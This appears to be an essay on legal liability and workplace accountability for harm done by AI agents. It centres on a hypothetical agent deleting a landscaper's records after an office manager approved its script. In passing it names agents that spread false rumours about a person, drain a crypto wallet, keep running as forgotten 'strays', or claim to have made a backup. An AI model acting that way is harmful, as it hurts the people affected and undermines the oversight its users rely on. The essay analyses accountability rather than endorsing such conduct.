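Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. In the earlier example, a supplier that understood the law would build the $1,000 check under either rule. Under negligence, it could then stop because it had been reasonable, and the remaining $6,000 would fall on customers and their clients. Under strict liability, the supplier would pay that $6,000 too, so it would keep looking for cheaper ways to reduce it, including ones no court would have thought to require.

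Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare people who use AI agents to principals, which in ordinary law are the people or companies an agent acts for. Because software has no intentions, they would judge both it and those who use it by objective standards. Depending on the task, these could be negligence, strict liability, or the very high standard that applies to someone who manages another person's money. For the landscaper, this probably means the manager's firm pays, which is convenient because the landscaper knows the firm and may never have heard of the supplier.

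Pearson (2026) instead proposes a negligence shield for end users, because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them. The shield would protect the office manager, who had no way to judge the script. But if her firm also counted as an end user, it would be protected too, even though it assigned her the job and didn't buy backups. A shield makes more sense for individual approvers than for the businesses that deploy agents.

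Strict liability for the supplier gives the strongest incentive to improve prompts, while strict liability for the deployer gives the strongest incentive to restrict access and keep backups. A law could make both liable to the victim and let them settle the split between themselves afterwards, much as British insurers will do with carmakers. This would also help victims when the supplier is abroad or the deployer cannot pay.

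Some legal scholars resist a general rule. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that most agents run on. Negligence is flexible, which is useful when the same model might write poems or operate machinery. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, want different rules for different kinds of AI harm. Before modern agents existed, Rachum-Twaig (2020) argued that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance are each inadequate for AI-based robots. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

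Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a Roman rule that suggests a compromise. Enslaved people had no legal standing, but they could trade using a fund that their owner had set aside. If they acted on the owner's direct orders, the owner was liable for the full debt. Otherwise the owner's liability could be limited to the value of the fund. A modern version might cap a user's liability at the spending limit they gave the agent. It would have to define orders carefully. Otherwise a supplier would argue that every approval was an order, and users who clicked "approve" would owe more than users whose agents never asked for approval.

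### Dogs, foxes and wolves

In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, explains a framework he developed with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. It would sort agents, like canines, by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely a responsible party controls them.

| | Someone clearly answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
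|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount the airline doesn't want to honour | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a person who rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent empties someone's crypto wallet |

Weinstock draws on the Charter of the Forest, a medieval English law, to suggest different rules for each kind of agent. A bank's website might admit only agents with a digital "collar" that identifies an owner, and a shop might let unidentified agents browse but not buy. He also worries about strays, agents that somebody started for a task and then forgot.

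The framework is most useful for victims who can't find anyone to sue. A collar would have helped the landscaper if the agent had come from an unknown address on the internet. In the office manager's case, the agent has too many possible owners, since the supplier trained it, her firm paid for it and she told it what to do. In Weinstock's examples, the owner is the organisation that put the system to use, which suggests that the firm is the owner here.

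SmarterArticles describes the proposal as placing liability on "whoever actually holds the leash". This works if holding the leash means choosing the agent and its permissions. If it means answering prompts, the manager could be liable for risks that she was never told about. Attaching her name to the agent would make the moral crumple zone easier to form.

Older animal law has a better answer to that problem. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* explains that under traditional common law, anyone who keeps a wolf is strictly liable for what it does, even if it has always been tame. The owner of a domestic animal was traditionally strictly liable only after learning that it was dangerous. By analogy, a supplier might become strictly liable for a hazard once it knows about it. Under such a rule, the reply to the Cursor user, which called deletions inside scripts a "known limitation",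 would have exposed the supplier to strict liability.

### Naming an accountable human

Weinstock suggests that agents may one day need something like incorporation so that people can sue them. Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees. In a paper excerpted in *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, she argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, corporations, temple idols and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace, but an agent may have no such person behind it.

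This is a good reason to name an accountable person. MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG advise companies to name a human for every decision and to govern the whole system. In September 2026, they asked 29 experts about a related claim: "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72 percent agreed. One of them, the software executive Amit Shah, said that calling agents autonomous enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail.

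The two pieces of advice conflict mainly because of the words "every decision". If fifty employees each answer thirty requests a day, the company has to name someone for 1,500 decisions daily. No director can follow them all, so the company will name the employees who approved the requests. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* also makes the user accountable. In workflows that humans lead, it assigns accountability for outputs and oversight to the person or team deploying an agent.

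A company can avoid much of this by naming one person for each agent rather than for each approval. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* recommends a named owner who answers for an agent's behaviour as well as its benefits. There are far fewer agents than approvals, so the owner can be someone senior enough to change the permissions, pay for backups and switch the agent off. The company should name only someone to whom it can give those powers. It should also record the name before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet knows who will be embarrassed by it.

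The named owner would have to give people an explanation, organise the repair and find out who else contributed. The owner needn't be the only one to blame or pay. A well-informed owner would help an investigator reach the supplier and whoever set the agent's scope.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released in January 2026, sets a similar condition for people meant to be in control. According to Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), the framework defines meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, capacity to intervene, and traceability. The office manager could intervene, and the log made the decision traceable to her, but she didn't understand the script, which a company would miss if it checked only for a reject button and a log.

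### One deletion under each scheme

The schemes would treat the landscaper's lost accounts quite differently.

| Scheme | Who would pay the landscaper | Who would have most reason to prevent the next deletion | What the manager would still owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest cost avoider | Probably the firm, which lacked a backup, or the supplier if a recoverable folder was cheaper | Whoever has to pay | Facts that only she knows |
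| Rule modelled on British cars | An insurer first, then the company responsible | The supplier | A proper response to an adequate prompt |
| Liability by autonomy level | The firm and the supplier, in disputed shares | Both, though the supplier could add prompts to lower its share | Supervision she is able to provide |
| Strict liability for suppliers | The supplier | The supplier | Ordinary care, as part of her job |
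| Strict liability for deployers | The firm | The firm | Ordinary care, as part of her job |
| Harvard's canine framework | The agent's owner, probably the firm | The owner | Little, unless she counts as the owner |
| A named owner for each agent | Whoever existing law makes liable | The owner, if the firm gives that person real powers | An honest account of what she saw |

The last scheme is the only one a firm can adopt without waiting for a new law, but by itself it does not help the landscaper. It would work best alongside a rule on compensation.

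None of the schemes allows the manager to approve a deletion she knows is harmful. They also depend on her saying when she can't judge a request, which she will do only if her employer makes it safe.

### Refusals, records and investigations at work

An employee has authority to refuse if she can reject a request, or pass it to someone else, without being penalized. A rule granting that authority isn't enough if her boss measures how fast she works. If she passes all thirty of an afternoon's requests to a colleague, at $20 of his time each, the firm spends $600 and learns what it costs to supervise the agent properly. It may then restrict the agent to copies of the firm's files, or stop using it. If she approves everything instead, the firm doesn't see that cost until it has lost records.

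Approvers who can't judge a request also shouldn't have to click "reject", which implies that the agent is wrong. A third button, "I can't judge this", would send the request to someone who can read code. The firm should count these answers separately from rejections, because a lot of them means that it is asking the wrong person.

The firm should keep a record of what the approver saw, including:

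- the exact text and any warnings on the screen, and whether details were hidden behind a link;
- what the agent had told her, such as a claim that it had made a backup;
- any earlier attempt that an automatic check had blocked;
- how many requests she had already handled that day, and which ones she had refused.

She should be able to get a copy of the record, even after leaving the firm. The record can also hurt her, because it would show that the developer never opened the script, and a suspicious employer could use it to monitor how long everyone spends on each prompt. Limiting its use to investigations and improving the prompts would reduce that danger, though employees would have to trust the firm to respect the limit.

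After an AI agent causes harm, the firm has to decide how to treat the person who approved the action. Aviation and health care use an approach called "just culture", which separates honest mistakes, risky habits and recklessness. An honest mistake calls for support and a better system. A risky habit, such as approving scripts without opening them because they have always been fine, calls for coaching and for removing whatever encourages it. Punishment is reserved for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

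Investigators often use a substitution test, in which they ask whether a similarly trained person in the same situation might well have done the same thing. The test gives a clear result for Three Mile Island, because the crew at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 percent of the testers let a dangerous command through, so if a firm dismissed an employee for doing this, her replacement would probably do it too.

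The test can excuse too much. If every developer in an office has stopped reading scripts, each of them passes the test, even though any of them could read a script. Investigators then have to ask whether the group's habit was reasonable and who let it develop. They should also judge a person's choice by what that person knew at the time, not by how it turned out.

The manager who chose the agent has an interest in finding that the person who approved its actions was reckless, so somebody else should decide that. A fair investigation also encourages people to report near misses. If the office manager can safely say in her first week that she doesn't understand the requests, the firm learns about the problem while it still has its records.

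Just culture still holds people responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* recommends building "shared narratives" instead of assigning blame, and presents the Tempe crash as a case in which nobody could name a single culprit. But prosecutors did name one, the safety driver. A shared story about what went wrong is valuable, but it should end with specific people, including people well above the approver, being required to make specific changes.

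### Whether protected approvers grow careless

People who don't bear the consequences of their mistakes may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is a fair objection to protecting approvers. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, also reports growing evidence that AI weakens its users' sense of responsibility for the results. Removing the remaining consequences could weaken it further.

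The objection is strongest for people like the developer, who could have opened the script in a few seconds and might well have done so under threat of a reprimand. It is weak for the office manager, who couldn't read the code even under threat. She would either reject everything or approve everything and worry about it. Anthropic's experiment can't measure how much more careful people become when they have something to lose.

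Protection can also be partial. Approvers could remain responsible for harm they knew about, reckless choices, and failing to act on a clear warning they understood. A consumer who gets compensation could still bear the first $200 of a loss. Consumers already have some reason to take care, since money can't replace some losses, such as deleted family photographs.

Suppliers are subject to moral hazard too. A supplier's careless design decision affects every customer, while an approver's carelessness usually affects only one firm, so a rule that has to tolerate carelessness from one of them will generally do less damage by tolerating the approver's.

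### Whether supplier liability costs too much

Suppliers that have to pay for more harm will charge more. In the example with the automatic check, a strictly liable supplier would spend $1,000 on the check and $6,000 on compensation for every 1,000 actions. If it passed on the full cost, its customers would pay $7,000 more but would no longer bear $20,000 in losses. On average they would be $13,000 better off, though the higher price may be more obvious to them than the risk was.

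Some users would be worse off, even if the average user gained. A hobbyist whose files are worth little might expect to lose only $500 per 1,000 actions, and would pay $7,000 to avoid that loss. Suppliers could charge according to what the agent can access, or offer a cheap version that works only on copies of files. They could also agree with business customers to cap liability, as they do now, as long as the cap didn't apply to outsiders such as the landscaper.

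A harder problem arises when an agent benefits people who don't pay its supplier. For example, an agent that repairs security flaws in free software protects everyone who uses that software. If the supplier had to pay for all of the agent's mistakes but earned money from only a small part of the benefit, it might withdraw a product that does far more good than harm. Herbosch counts this "benefit externalization" among the few features of AI that challenge existing law, and favours adjusting the current rules over replacing them. One adjustment would be to keep negligence for agents of this kind and reserve strict liability for commercial products.

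Insurance would help smaller suppliers, who could not survive one large claim. Abraham and Sharkey expect that how much liability is reasonable to impose will depend partly on whether insurance is available. An insurer could also require planted test requests or recoverable deletions before selling a policy, which might improve prompts faster than lawsuits would. But if no insurer will cover a certain use at an affordable price, small suppliers will have to stay out of it, and the large companies will face less competition.

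Liability would probably delay some products, and how bad this is depends on what they would have done in the meantime. Delaying an agent that sorts copies of old invoices wastes time and protects almost nobody, but a small firm would benefit from the delay of an agent that would have permanently deleted its only customer records after showing an office manager a file name.
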